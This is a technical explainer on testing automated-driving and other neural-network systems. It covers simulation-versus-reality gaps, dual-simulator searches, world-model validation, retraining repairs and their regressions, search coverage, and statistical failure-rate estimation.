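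To separate this error from the simulator's own, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track. On a measure that combines metres and seconds, the simulated paths differed from the real ones by 0.9 to 1.4 on average, but from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4. Randomness therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap, and the rest must come from factors such as vehicle physics, sensor data or a slightly different starting position.

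Even a confirmed failure can have a different cause from the one an engineer suspects. One variation produced two unsafe track runs. In the first, Apollo apparently failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. In the second, the fault seems to have been in the planning software, which kept switching between yielding and driving on. If the suspected triggering condition affects detection, the second run doesn't confirm it, even though that run was also unsafe.

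Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs. Smaller cars make physical tests less expensive, and in *Mind the Gap!* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared one with its digital twin. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues cite that work as evidence that failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to a physical car. They add that results from a small car don't automatically apply to a full-size one.

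The review, from October 2026, covers 235 studies. Of these, 132 compared simulation directly with reality, but mostly on quantities such as detection accuracy or speed. Only eight reported how often runs passed or failed, or how often a person had to take over. There is thus very little evidence on whether a test would have the same outcome in reality, although there is plenty on whether simulated images and movements resemble real ones.

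About three quarters of the studies tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, usually one part at a time. For example, a generative network can make the images more realistic, while the other drivers in the simulation still don't behave like real ones.

### Comparing two simulators

A second simulator is much easier to arrange than a test track. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes digital siblings, an approach that runs separate searches in two simulators, exchanges the resulting tests and prioritizes those with the same outcome in both. A failure that occurs in both is less likely to be a quirk of one simulator. But two simulators can share a mistake. If neither models glare, a scenario that would dazzle a real camera passes in both. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that agreement between simulators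 implies agreement with physical tests.

In *SimFusion*, published in November 2026, Sorokin and colleagues use agreement for a different purpose, to save time. They pair a detailed simulator with a fast one that has simplified physics and gives the driving software the true positions of other road users instead of sensor data. The fast simulator completes a test 1.8 to 4 times as quickly. The method works as follows:

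1. Engineers run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and record whether the verdicts agree.
2. They train a classifier to estimate the probability of agreement from a scenario's parameters.
3. They choose a threshold for trusting the fast simulator, in this case 0.8.
4. NSGA-II, the evolutionary search, proposes new scenarios. One with an estimated probability of 0.9 runs in the fast simulator, and one with 0.6 runs in the detailed simulator.
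5. The search uses the scores from both simulators to create the next scenarios.
6. At the end, engineers rerun the fast simulator's failures in the detailed one and count only those that fail again.

The simulators agreed on whether a scenario passed or failed in 78.5% of the 592 scenarios for Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, which only plans the car's path. Nearly all the agreement was on passes, so these rates overstate how well the simulators agreed on failures. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one, roughly 7% failed in both for Autoware Mini and 4% for FrenetiX.

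It is also unclear whether the fast simulator more often misses failures or reports false ones. Sorokin and colleagues write that it more often misses them, but their precision and recall figures imply the opposite.

The next table shows how many failures each method found in the same time, averaged over six searches. The surrogate method, by Jodat and colleagues, skips a simulation when a statistical model predicts the result with enough confidence.

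| Scenario | Fast only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |
| Average | 8 | 74 | 96 | 156 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. It also found more kinds of failure. The 31% appears to leave out the 592 detailed runs used to train the classifier, and including them lowers the reduction to about 18%. Engineers can reuse the classifier, so these training runs make up a smaller share of the total with each further search.

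The classifier's F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.87 make it look better than it is. If agreement is as common as in the sample, a rule that always predicted agreement would score about 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX. Sorokin and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment that chose the simulator at random for each scenario. SimFusion found 17% more failures than random choice for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX, so the classifier does help, but much of the advantage seems to come simply from using two simulators.

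Sorokin and colleagues call the failures in the table "validated", meaning that they also occurred in the detailed simulator. They did not test any of these scenarios with a real car.

### False alarms and missed failures

A simulator can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a scenario that fails in the simulator but would pass in reality, and a *missed failure* is one that passes in the simulator but would fail in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time, but missed failures are more dangerous because nobody investigates them.

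Recreating simulated failures on a track can reveal false alarms, but not failures the simulator missed. Suppose engineers recreate all 20 failures from 1,000 random simulations, and 12 happen again. The other 8 were false alarms, but the engineers haven't tested the 980 scenarios that passed in simulation. If 2% of those would fail on the track, the simulator missed about 20 failures, more than the 12 real ones it found.

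The only way to estimate missed failures is to also test some of the scenarios that passed in simulation. Fremont and colleagues did this in 15 of their 23 track runs and found one unsafe run. They had deliberately included variations close to failure, so the rate for ordinary passes may be lower. Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and ran them in the detailed one. Of these, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% failed for FrenetiX. A pass in the fast simulator is therefore weak evidence of a pass in the detailed simulator, and even weaker evidence that a real car would pass.

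The sample must be random and fairly large. If engineers repeat 60 randomly chosen passes and none fails, up to 5% of all passes could still be missed failures. For this reason, Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to publish all four combinations of simulated and real pass/fail results, and to separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark.

Engineers can make the simulated test stricter so that it misses fewer real failures, but it will also produce more false alarms. For example, if they require 2 metres of distance in the simulator to be confident of 1 metre on the road, a car that stops 1.7 metres short of a pedestrian fails the test.

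### Learned world models

A *world model* is a network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. Given recent camera images and the car's next action, it generates the images that follow, so a driving system can drive inside it as in any other simulator. Nobody has to build the streets by hand or program the physics, but that also means there are no equations to check, and there is no recording to compare with the result when the situation is invented.

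*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer et al., 2026) traces the main weakness to the training data. The world model learns from recordings of human drivers, who rarely steer towards a wall. If the tested system does so, the world model has little to base its prediction on and might generate a convincing video in which the car drifts back into its lane. A search for failures is likely to make this worse because it moves towards the unusual situations that the recordings lack.

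The July 2026 proposal sets out five levels of evidence. A world model has to pass each level before reaching the next.

| Level | What developers have to show | What a verdict is worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays stable | Nothing |
| L1 | Different actions lead to suitably different videos | Nothing yet, since the reactions may still be wrong |
| L2 | Reactions match reality under stated conditions and for a stated time, and the model refuses other inputs | Valid within those limits |
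| L3 | Engineers can tell whether a failure at or beyond the limits comes from the world model or the driving system | Still valid only within the limits |
| L4 | Results within the limits correlate with results in reality | Counts as evidence for safety |

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving world models, Vista and Epona. The model with better visual quality was worse at following the car's actions. This shows that good-looking video doesn't guarantee a correct reaction, though two models are too few to establish a general rule.

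Oefinger and colleagues have not yet shown that the ladder's levels are sufficient or in the right order, and they acknowledge that L2 still lacks general methods for recognising inputs outside the training data. L4 may also be too weak a requirement, because a world model could rank ten driving systems correctly and still be wrong about whether one of them hits a particular pedestrian. For now, a failure in a world model is best treated as a case to test in a conventional simulator.

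### An order of checks for one condition

Suppose a search suggests that a car brakes too late for pedestrians when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon. Engineers can start with the quickest checks and stop as soon as one shows that the failure isn't real.

1. **Watch the recording.** A car that drives through a barrier or a street that disappears points to a bug in the simulator.
2. **Repeat the run with and without the condition.** Ten runs with a low sun and ten with a high sun, with everything else unchanged, are a reasonable start. If 8 of the first ten fail and 1 of the second ten, chance is an unlikely explanation. A result of 6 against 3 could easily be chance and calls for more runs.
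3. **Vary the settings that nobody knows exactly.** These include the computer's delay and the strength of the brakes. If the verdict changes within the plausible range, it is unresolved until someone has measured the setting on the real car.
4. **Run the detector on real recordings.** Drives along the same streets with a low and a high sun show whether glare affects detection outside the simulator. They don't show whether the car would brake in time.
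5. **Try a second simulator.** It should calculate light and camera images differently from the first. Engineers also have to check that the car and the pedestrian follow the same paths in both, or they may be comparing two different scenarios.
6. **Go to the track.** The crew runs the scenario several times with a low sun and several times with a high one, and logs when the software detects the dummy. The condition is confirmed only if detection is late as well as the braking.

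In steps 5 and 6, engineers should include some scenarios that passed in simulation, such as one with the sun at 12 degrees. If glare affects the real camera more than the simulated one, the real car may also fail at 12 degrees, which would mean the 10-degree limit is too low.

There is less to check for a camera that watches the driver, because a single image involves no traffic or vehicle physics. New photographs of several people can replace tests on a track.

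## Repairing the system and testing the repair

Suppose these checks confirm that a low sun makes the car brake too late for pedestrians. Before choosing a fix, engineers need to know which part of the car is at fault. If the car still brakes too late when its planning software receives the pedestrian's true position, the fault is in that software or the brakes, and retraining the detector won't help.

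### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | In the low-sun example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the network | Add training images with a low sun | No new hardware, no loss of function | May cause new failures |
| Change the sensors | Add a radar, which the sun cannot dazzle | Supplies information that the images lack | New parts in every car |
| Restrict the operational design domain | Drive more slowly, or not at all, in low sun | Works even if nobody understands the cause | The car becomes less useful |
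| Add a runtime monitor | Slow down when the detector seems unreliable | May catch conditions that no search has found | Misses some failures and raises false alarms |
| Hand over control | Ask the driver to take over before sunset | Does not depend on a better network | Needs an attentive driver and enough time |

Retraining can only work if the images contain the information the network needs. If glare has turned the pixels around a pedestrian white, retraining cannot recover her outline. A simple test is whether a person can find the pedestrian in the failing images.

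A restriction can be mild. In the low-sun example, the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs v + v²/12 metres to stop from speed v. To stop at least 1 metre short of a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, it must stop within 24 metres, which limits its speed to 12 m/s instead of 14. The car can calculate the sun's height from the time and its position, so it can apply this limit without relying on the camera affected by glare. A shadow on a driver's face is harder to exclude, because only the camera would detect it.

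Handing control to the driver suits conditions that the car can predict. At 14 m/s, the car travels 70 metres in five seconds, so a driver who needs five seconds to take over cannot avoid a pedestrian 25 metres ahead.

A *runtime monitor* runs alongside the network and estimates whether its current output is reliable. Attaoui and Pastore describe several kinds. Some use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Autoencoders rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large error is a warning. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs the monitored network several times with different neurons switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. An ensemble compares the outputs of several separately trained networks. Attaoui and Pastore cite a comparison on failures caused by having too few similar scenes in the training data. Dropout and ensembles did about equally well, and dropout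 did better than autoencoders. A carmaker often can't use an ensemble if its supplier delivers a single finished network.

### Retraining on generated failures

Fahmy and colleagues retrain a network on simulated images that fit SEDE's unsafe rules, 50 for each rule. Training starts from the network's current weights and also uses 5% of the old simulated training images and all the real training images.

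The old images help preserve what the network has already learned. Fahmy and colleagues keep some of the simulated ones because the real images don't cover every head position, but only a few because too many could teach the network features that photographs lack, such as very regular faces. They suggest at most about two simulated images for every real one, although their own training sets for the two head networks contained about three.

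They compared this recipe with two others that add the same number of simulated images. One adds random images, and the other uses HUDD to pick random images close to the clusters of failures. The table shows accuracy on real test photographs, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial points, IEE-Faces | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
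| Head direction, IEE-Faces | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head direction, IEE-Humans | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |

Random images made two of the three networks worse. Both were trained with the less realistic simulator, and Fahmy and colleagues suspect that its random images rarely contain the conditions that cause failures. Attaoui and Pastore also found that images from a guided search improved their Mars network more than random images did.

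The absolute gains are probably too high, because in each repetition Fahmy and colleagues retrained the network three times and kept the version that did best on the test photographs. If chance makes the accuracy of retrained networks vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three will on average be 1.7 points above the mean. That would account for over a third of the 4.5-point gain for the first head network, but for little of the 18.7-point gain for the other. Networks from all three recipes were selected this way, so the selection doesn't explain SEDE's lead.

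A different problem does favour SEDE over random images. SEDE derives its rules from clusters of failing photographs in the same test set, so SEDE and HUDD both use information about the test that the random method lacks. The gain on new photographs could be smaller, especially for the head networks, whose test photographs all show one person.

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by dividing the data into three sets. The repair set supplies the failures, the validation set is used to choose which repaired network to keep, and the test set is used only for the final result. For a driver camera, no person should appear in more than one set.

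### An aircraft that strayed from the centre line

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) follows one system from the search for failures to the test of the repair. TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a hand-written controller steers using these estimates. Boeing did not tell its partners at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so the Berkeley team had to find gaps in the training data by testing the system.

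In each test, the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line. It had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there until the run ended after 30 seconds. If c(t) is its distance from the line in metres, the robustness is

ρ = min over 10 ≤ t ≤ 30 of (1.5 − c(t)).

The team ran more than 4,000 random scenarios in the X-Plane flight simulator, varying the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% of them and left the runway in 9.1%. Failures were so common that the team didn't need a guided search to find them.

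Plotting the robustness against each parameter revealed several conditions:

- **Early morning.** The aircraft consistently failed to follow the line, apparently because of the dim light.
- **A stretch between 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway.** Here the aircraft veered off completely, with a robustness of about −30. The airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and the simulated images showed no clear markings there.
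- **Afternoons without clouds.** Performance was erratic, although the images were bright and clear. At 8 in the morning, dark clouds had made the system worse, but at 2 in the afternoon they made it better.

Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appears in the camera image shortly after noon and is much fainter under clouds. To test whether the shadow explained the erratic afternoon results, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with the simulator's shadows on and once with them off. Without shadows, the erratic results disappeared. They then reran the failed simulations with the true distance and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the controller was not at fault.

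They trained three new versions of the network, each with as many images as the original. The first used random scenes. The second spread the scenes more evenly over the parameter ranges. For the third, they took half of the images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, which includes the crossing, and another 35% from the first 400 metres, where the retrained network also had difficulty.

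| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Emphasis on the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from more varied images, not from the emphasis on known failures. This seems to contradict Fahmy and colleagues' results with random images, but TaxiNet's training and test images came from the same simulator, so random simulated images can fill gaps in the training data without having to resemble photographs.

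With the last version, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the crossing any more, though it still typically strayed several metres from the line. But on the rest of the runway, this version did worse than the other two retrained versions. The overall figure of 86% doesn't show this because it averages over all starting positions.

A further experiment shows the same effect more strongly. Fremont and colleagues continued training the version based on random scenes and enlarged its training set by 20%. The share of successful runs rose from 82% to 85% when the added images were random, but fell to 73% when they all showed the crossing. The researchers do not consider even the best version safe enough, since it still failed in 14% of runs, and they describe TaxiNet as a prototype not intended for deployment.

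### Repairs that move the problem elsewhere

Recent studies have found this trade-off in many kinds of network. A study by You and colleagues tested 16 repair methods, including HUDD, on five image classifiers. A method fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering overall accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases. Methods that changed the network more tended to fix more errors but also to break more correct answers. HUDD was among the best at raising accuracy, but it made the networks easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the images. On one dataset, the network classified 6.6% of all test images correctly before HUDD's repair but incorrectly after it.

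Engineers can limit this damage by making the repair more cautious, but the repair then corrects fewer errors. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto et al. (2025) repaired a classifier of car images at Fujitsu by changing a small number of weights. Their search rewarded every corrected image and penalised every newly misclassified one. When they allowed no new errors in either the training or the test data, they could correct very few images, sometimes one or none. You et al. instead kept the old network and combined its output with that of the repaired one, with some success.

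The most detailed evidence for driving software comes from *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, November 2026). *ContinualDrive* updated two planners, networks that choose a car's path, on recordings of human driving, one group of scenarios at a time. After a typical update to one planner, PlanTF, 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside the trained group changed from pass to fail or the reverse. The overall pass rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points because most of these changes cancelled out.

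Some of these changes come from randomness in retraining rather than from the new data. Two series of updates that differed only in their random seed ended with different verdicts on 7% to 23% of the scenarios. Engineers should therefore retrain more than once and compare the repaired networks with one another as well as with the original.

None of the 24 series in the main experiment produced a planner that was measurably better than the original in closed-loop tests. Those tests used only 56 scenarios, too few to detect small improvements, but all eight final planners that Li and colleagues tested on a larger set of 630 scored below the original. Li and colleagues trained the planners on recorded driving rather than generated failures, so the result doesn't show that SEDE's method would fail for a planner.

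Their results do support keeping old data. One group of scenarios was especially damaging to the other planner, Diffusion Planner. When this group came last in training, the closed-loop score fell from 0.82 to 0.32 after updates without old examples, but was 0.83 when each update included some examples from earlier groups. Both versions froze the original network and trained only small added modules called adapters. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) reports that a specialised adapter reduced forgetting in a driving model, but the ordinary adapters used by Li and colleagues did not prevent this drop.

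The results of retraining also depend on which new examples are used. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), further training on expert drives through the scenarios where the network needed to improve raised a driving score only from 60.67 to 60.79. Training on situations that the network had driven itself into raised it to 67.34 after two rounds, probably because expert recordings contain few such situations. But training a network to recover from mistakes can be too narrow and leave it worse at ordinary driving. In *LaWanle*, driving networks retrained to cope with artificial pushes off course left the road 6 to 11 times on 57 ordinary turns, compared with once for the control.

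### Testing the repair

For the low-sun example, engineers who have retrained the detector need at least four tests:

1. **New scenarios from the same rule.** These have a sun below 10 degrees but use streets, pedestrians and speeds that were not in the retraining set. If the network still fails here, it may have memorised the training images.
2. **Scenarios just outside the rule.** A sun at 12 degrees shows whether the repair has merely moved the boundary. Scenarios at night or under heavy cloud show whether the detector now does worse in other light.
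3. **The old test set, case by case.** If 900 of 1,000 scenarios passed before and 910 pass now, the repair may have fixed 10 and broken none, or fixed 60 and broken 50. Engineers should look at each newly broken scenario, because one of them may be more dangerous than the original problem.
4. **A new search.** The old failures cannot reveal weaknesses that the repair has created. The new search should have at least as many runs as the original one, or a lower number of failures may only reflect less effort.

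*Bug2Scenario* (2026) offers a way to prepare the first two tests. The method generates variations of one failure and checks that each still fails through the same mechanism. After an update, engineers rerun the variations to see whether the mechanism persists, weakens or disappears.

The new search can look directly for damage. For every scenario p, engineers run both versions of the system and calculate

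Δ(p) = ρ_new(p) − ρ_old(p).

A search that minimises Δ looks for scenarios in which the repair has reduced the safety margin most. If the car stopped 6 metres from a pedestrian before the repair and stops 2 metres away after it, Δ is −4, although both runs pass. This search takes twice as many simulations as an ordinary one. It also misses failures that both versions share, so engineers need an ordinary search as well. Fremont and colleagues searched the TaxiNet version they had retrained on random scenes, and about 1,200 runs were enough to show that most of the remaining failures occurred around the runway crossing.

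Li and colleagues' experiment gives another reason to test driving software in closed loop. A check on the average error of the planned path would have approved 6 of 12 updated versions of PlanTF, but all 6 scored lower than the original on every closed-loop measure.

Other remedies need the same tests. A monitor that slows the car unnecessarily brings back the risk of a rear-end collision, and a new sensor changes the data that the rest of the software receives. Engineers should also repeat some of the physical tests that confirmed the original failure, since a repair may work only on simulated images.

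Even then, a repair may fail in traffic. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, updated its software because its cars could pass stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator began to review in November 2026 whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said that every affected car had the new software. The update may still have had an effect, because the cars may have encountered many more school buses afterwards. To measure the effect, the regulator would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the update.

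## What a search cannot establish

Suppose engineers repair the low-sun failure and run a new search, and the car never hits a pedestrian in 2,000 simulated runs. This is weak evidence that the car is safe. The search may have missed a failure region, or the simulator may have no parameter for a condition that would cause a crash.

### Regions and causes that a search misses

With random sampling, engineers can calculate the risk of missing a failure. If one scenario in 10,000 fails, 2,000 random runs have an 82% chance (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of missing every failing scenario. There is no such formula for a guided search, because each new scenario depends on the scores of earlier ones. If glare affects the camera only when the sun is straight ahead and between 4 and 5 degrees above the horizon, the scores for other sun positions may show no sign of the problem, in which case they won't guide the search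 toward it.

More runs reduce this risk, but they don't help with a missing parameter. Crash reports can supply missing conditions, but Parashar and Fan's method, which was designed to widen the range of scenarios, left out 88% of the 1,911 reports with a readable description. In the 235 reports they kept, both vehicles were going straight or turning. Their simulator could easily reproduce these movements, unlike others such as reversing.

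Listing conditions systematically helps, but their combinations soon become too numerous to test. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 factors that degrade a car's camera, in five groups such as wear, usage and environment. Combining factors only within each group gives 252 situations in total, while combining them across all five groups would give more than 80 million. The 252 situations leave out a scratched lens in low light, because it involves two groups. The earlier work that the factors come from also leaves out reflections that make objects appear twice.

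### How much of a failure region a search covers

NSGA-II is a *Pareto-based* search, which prefers scenarios that no other scenario dominates. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, argue that this preference is a poor way to map a failure region. With two scores, the best trade-offs typically form a curve, while the failures fill an area, so a search that closes in on the curve leaves most of the area unexplored. In the pedestrian example, the algorithm dropped scenario C, a crash at 4 m/s, because scenario B scored higher on both severity and room.

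The argument applies to the scenarios that remain at the end of a search. Engineers can also keep the failures found earlier in the search, which may cover more of the area, so an experiment is needed to answer the question.

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati tested an automated parking system from industry in a simulator. A pedestrian steps out from behind an object, and the search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian sets off. To find out where the failures were, they first ran a grid of 25 values per parameter, or 15,625 scenarios. They then gave each search method 2,000 runs, repeated this ten times and counted every failure found along the way. They measured coverage by the average distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure that the search had found:

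CID = (1/|Z|) × Σ min ‖z − a‖,

where the sum runs over all failing grid points z in the set Z, and the minimum is over all failures a that the search found. A lower value means better coverage.

The table shows the averages for three failure rules. The diverse version of NSGA-II also rewards scenarios that differ from earlier ones and replaces some weak scenarios with random ones. OMOPSO is a different kind of Pareto-based search, which moves a swarm of candidates through the parameter space.

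| Failure rule | Failing grid points | Random | NSGA-II | Diverse NSGA-II | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 558 (3.6%) | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Middle | 90 (0.6%) | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strictest | 62 (0.4%) | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random sampling had the best average every time, although under the strictest rule its lead over either version of NSGA-II could be due to chance. In a second experiment, on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, random sampling was significantly better than all three methods under every rule. Adding diversity closed about half the gap between NSGA-II and random sampling.

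In one run under the loosest rule, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random sampling found 89, but NSGA-II's failures were bunched together. An engineer who used those 429 failures to learn a rule for identifying unsafe cases would probably describe only part of the unsafe region.

The result doesn't show that random sampling is better at finding rare failures. Even the smallest failure region filled 0.4% of a space with only three parameters, so 2,000 random runs hit it about eight times on average. NSGA-II also found its first failure sooner, after 1.5 to 4.5 rounds on average, compared with 5 to 10 for random sampling. (The figures for random sampling look too high. If a round means 40 runs, as it does for NSGA-II, random sampling should usually find a failure in the first round under the loosest rule.)

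### What coverage figures leave out

Later studies report better coverage for guided searches, but they measure it differently. SimFusion, a method by Sorokin and colleagues that combines a fast and a detailed simulator, uses NSGA-II and reaches an average failure coverage of 94%. In the two scenarios with Autoware Mini, it covered 94% and 100%, while a search with only the detailed simulator covered 60% and 83%. These percentages can't all be shares of every possible failure, because the highway scenario, where SimFusion reached 88%, has eleven parameters, far too many for an exhaustive grid.

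A search can also cover the parameter space without finding every kind of failure in it. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) tests software for robots whose instrument must pivot around a fixed point, as in keyhole surgery. One method placed at least one test in each of 5,075 cells and still missed four failure patterns. A cell can contain both passing and failing inputs, so one passing test doesn't rule out failures elsewhere in it. A genetic algorithm that concentrated on risky areas produced the most failures and a wider range of patterns.

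*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) uses two coverage measures. The first is based on the share of each parameter's values that the search has tried, and it can be high after very few runs. With three parameters and ten values each, ten well-chosen runs include every value but only 1% of the 1,000 combinations. The second is the share of the boundary between passes and failures that the search has evaluated. It is more informative, but calculating it requires knowing where the boundary is, which in that study took an exhaustive grid of 1,152 trials.

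### Why the share of failing runs is not a failure rate

In the NSGA-II search, 429 of 2,000 runs (21%) failed, while only 3.6% of the grid points did. Neither figure shows how often the parking system would fail in use, because the search concentrates on failures and the grid gives every combination equal weight, although some speeds are much more common than others.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the rate that matters as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. Let F be a failure and E a triggering condition, such as a low sun. Every failure happens either with the condition or without it, so

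P(F) = P(F and E) + P(F and not E).

Each term on the right is the probability of a situation multiplied by the probability of failure in that situation, which gives

P(F) = P(E) × P(F given E) + P(not E) × P(F given not E).

Suppose the sun is low in 0.2% of a car's encounters with pedestrians. The car fails in 60% of these and in 0.1% of all others. The repair reduces the 60% to 1%. (All the figures are invented.)

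| | Exposure | Failures before | Contribution before | Failures after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 0.2% | 60% | 0.120% | 1% | 0.002% |
| Everything else | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.100% | 0.1% | 0.100% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.22% | | 0.10% |

The repair removes nearly all the failures in low sun but only about half of all failures. Further work on low sun could lower the total failure rate by at most another 0.002 percentage points. If the repair also doubles the failure rate in other conditions to 0.2%, the total rises back to 0.20%, which cancels most of the benefit.

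A search would overstate the repair's effect. If 80% of its runs have a low sun, 48% of all its runs fail before the repair and 0.8% fail afterwards. That is a 98% drop, while the real failure rate drops by 54%.

The total also depends on where the car drives. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) therefore describes each area of operation by how often each scenario occurs there, not just by which scenarios are possible. In a city where the sun is low in 2% of encounters, the unrepaired car with the same software would fail in 1.3% of all encounters, six times as often.

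Faults also differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM systems, in which more than 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a thousand such faults would prevent about as many failures as removing one that causes a failure every five years.

### When none of the runs fails

Engineers can put an upper limit on the failure rate if they draw scenarios at random, as often as each occurs in real operation. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

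(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound is 0.1%. With one failure, it rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

A car needs to be much better than the bound to have a good chance of passing such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.1%, it completes 3,000 runs without a failure only 5% of the time. At 0.01%, it does so 74% of the time.

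Runs that bound the overall failure rate can also leave a single condition almost untested. If the sun is low 0.2% of the time, only about six of the 3,000 runs include it. Even if all six pass, the failure rate in low sun could be as high as 39%.

The runs must also be independent. Patel and Jung tested whether lidar detectors kept the share of wrong detections below set limits in other conditions, such as rain or long distances. At the confidence level they chose, showing that the share is below 1% takes at least 368 independent units. Their data included thousands of frames, but frames recorded half a second apart show the same cars from almost the same position. When they counted each frame as independent, 168 of 240 tests gave a definite answer, but only 5 did when they counted each recorded sequence as one unit. One of their datasets had 67 sequences for testing, of which 9 to 12 were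 in rain.

A guided search that finds no failures doesn't meet these requirements, because its runs depend on one another and aren't drawn from real operation. The 2,000 runs at the start of this section therefore don't show that the failure rate is below 0.15%, even within the simulator. For a real car, engineers also have to account for the reality gap.

Road tests avoid that gap but take a long time. Under a *Poisson model*, which assumes that failures occur independently and at a constant rate per kilometre, a car must drive three million kilometres without a failure to show that it fails less than once per million kilometres. A software update can change the rate, so kilometres driven with the old version may no longer count. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce this effort for driver assistance and automated driving. They found several promising approaches, but all had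 substantial gaps and none could fully replace field tests.

### Reweighting deliberately difficult runs

*Importance sampling* lets engineers run difficult scenarios more often than they occur in reality and correct for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability density of scenario x in real operation and q(x) its density in the test. The indicator I(x) is 1 if the scenario fails and 0 if it passes. The failure rate is

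P(F) = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = ∫ I(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x) dx.

The second form is an average over scenarios drawn from q, so engineers can estimate it from n test runs as

P̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p/q is the *weight* of a run. Suppose engineers run 5,000 scenarios with a low sun and 5,000 without, using the failure rates from before the repair. A low-sun run has a weight of 0.002/0.5 = 0.004, and any other run has a weight of 0.998/0.5 = 1.996. With 3,000 failures in low sun and 5 elsewhere, the estimate is

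(3,000 × 0.004 + 5 × 1.996) / 10,000 = 0.22%.

With 3,000 failures in low sun, engineers can estimate that condition's contribution to within about 1%. But nearly half of the total comes from the other five failures, and another test might easily have produced three or eight. The estimate of the total is therefore hardly more precise than one from 10,000 ordinary random runs. Importance sampling helps most when engineers already know where nearly all the failures are.

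Importance sampling gives a wrong estimate when the test never samples a region where the system fails. If engineers test only in low sun, for example, their estimate is 0.12%, which is 0.10 percentage points too low. The calculated margin of error is small, so they cannot detect the mistake from the results. If they sample a failure region very rarely, the estimate is usually too low, but an occasional failure with an enormous weight makes it far too high. Engineers can limit the weights by drawing a tenth of the runs from the distribution of scenarios in real operation. No weight can then exceed 10, because q(x) is at least p(x)/10 everywhere. But a failure region that makes up one scenario in a million will still probably not appear in 10,000 runs.

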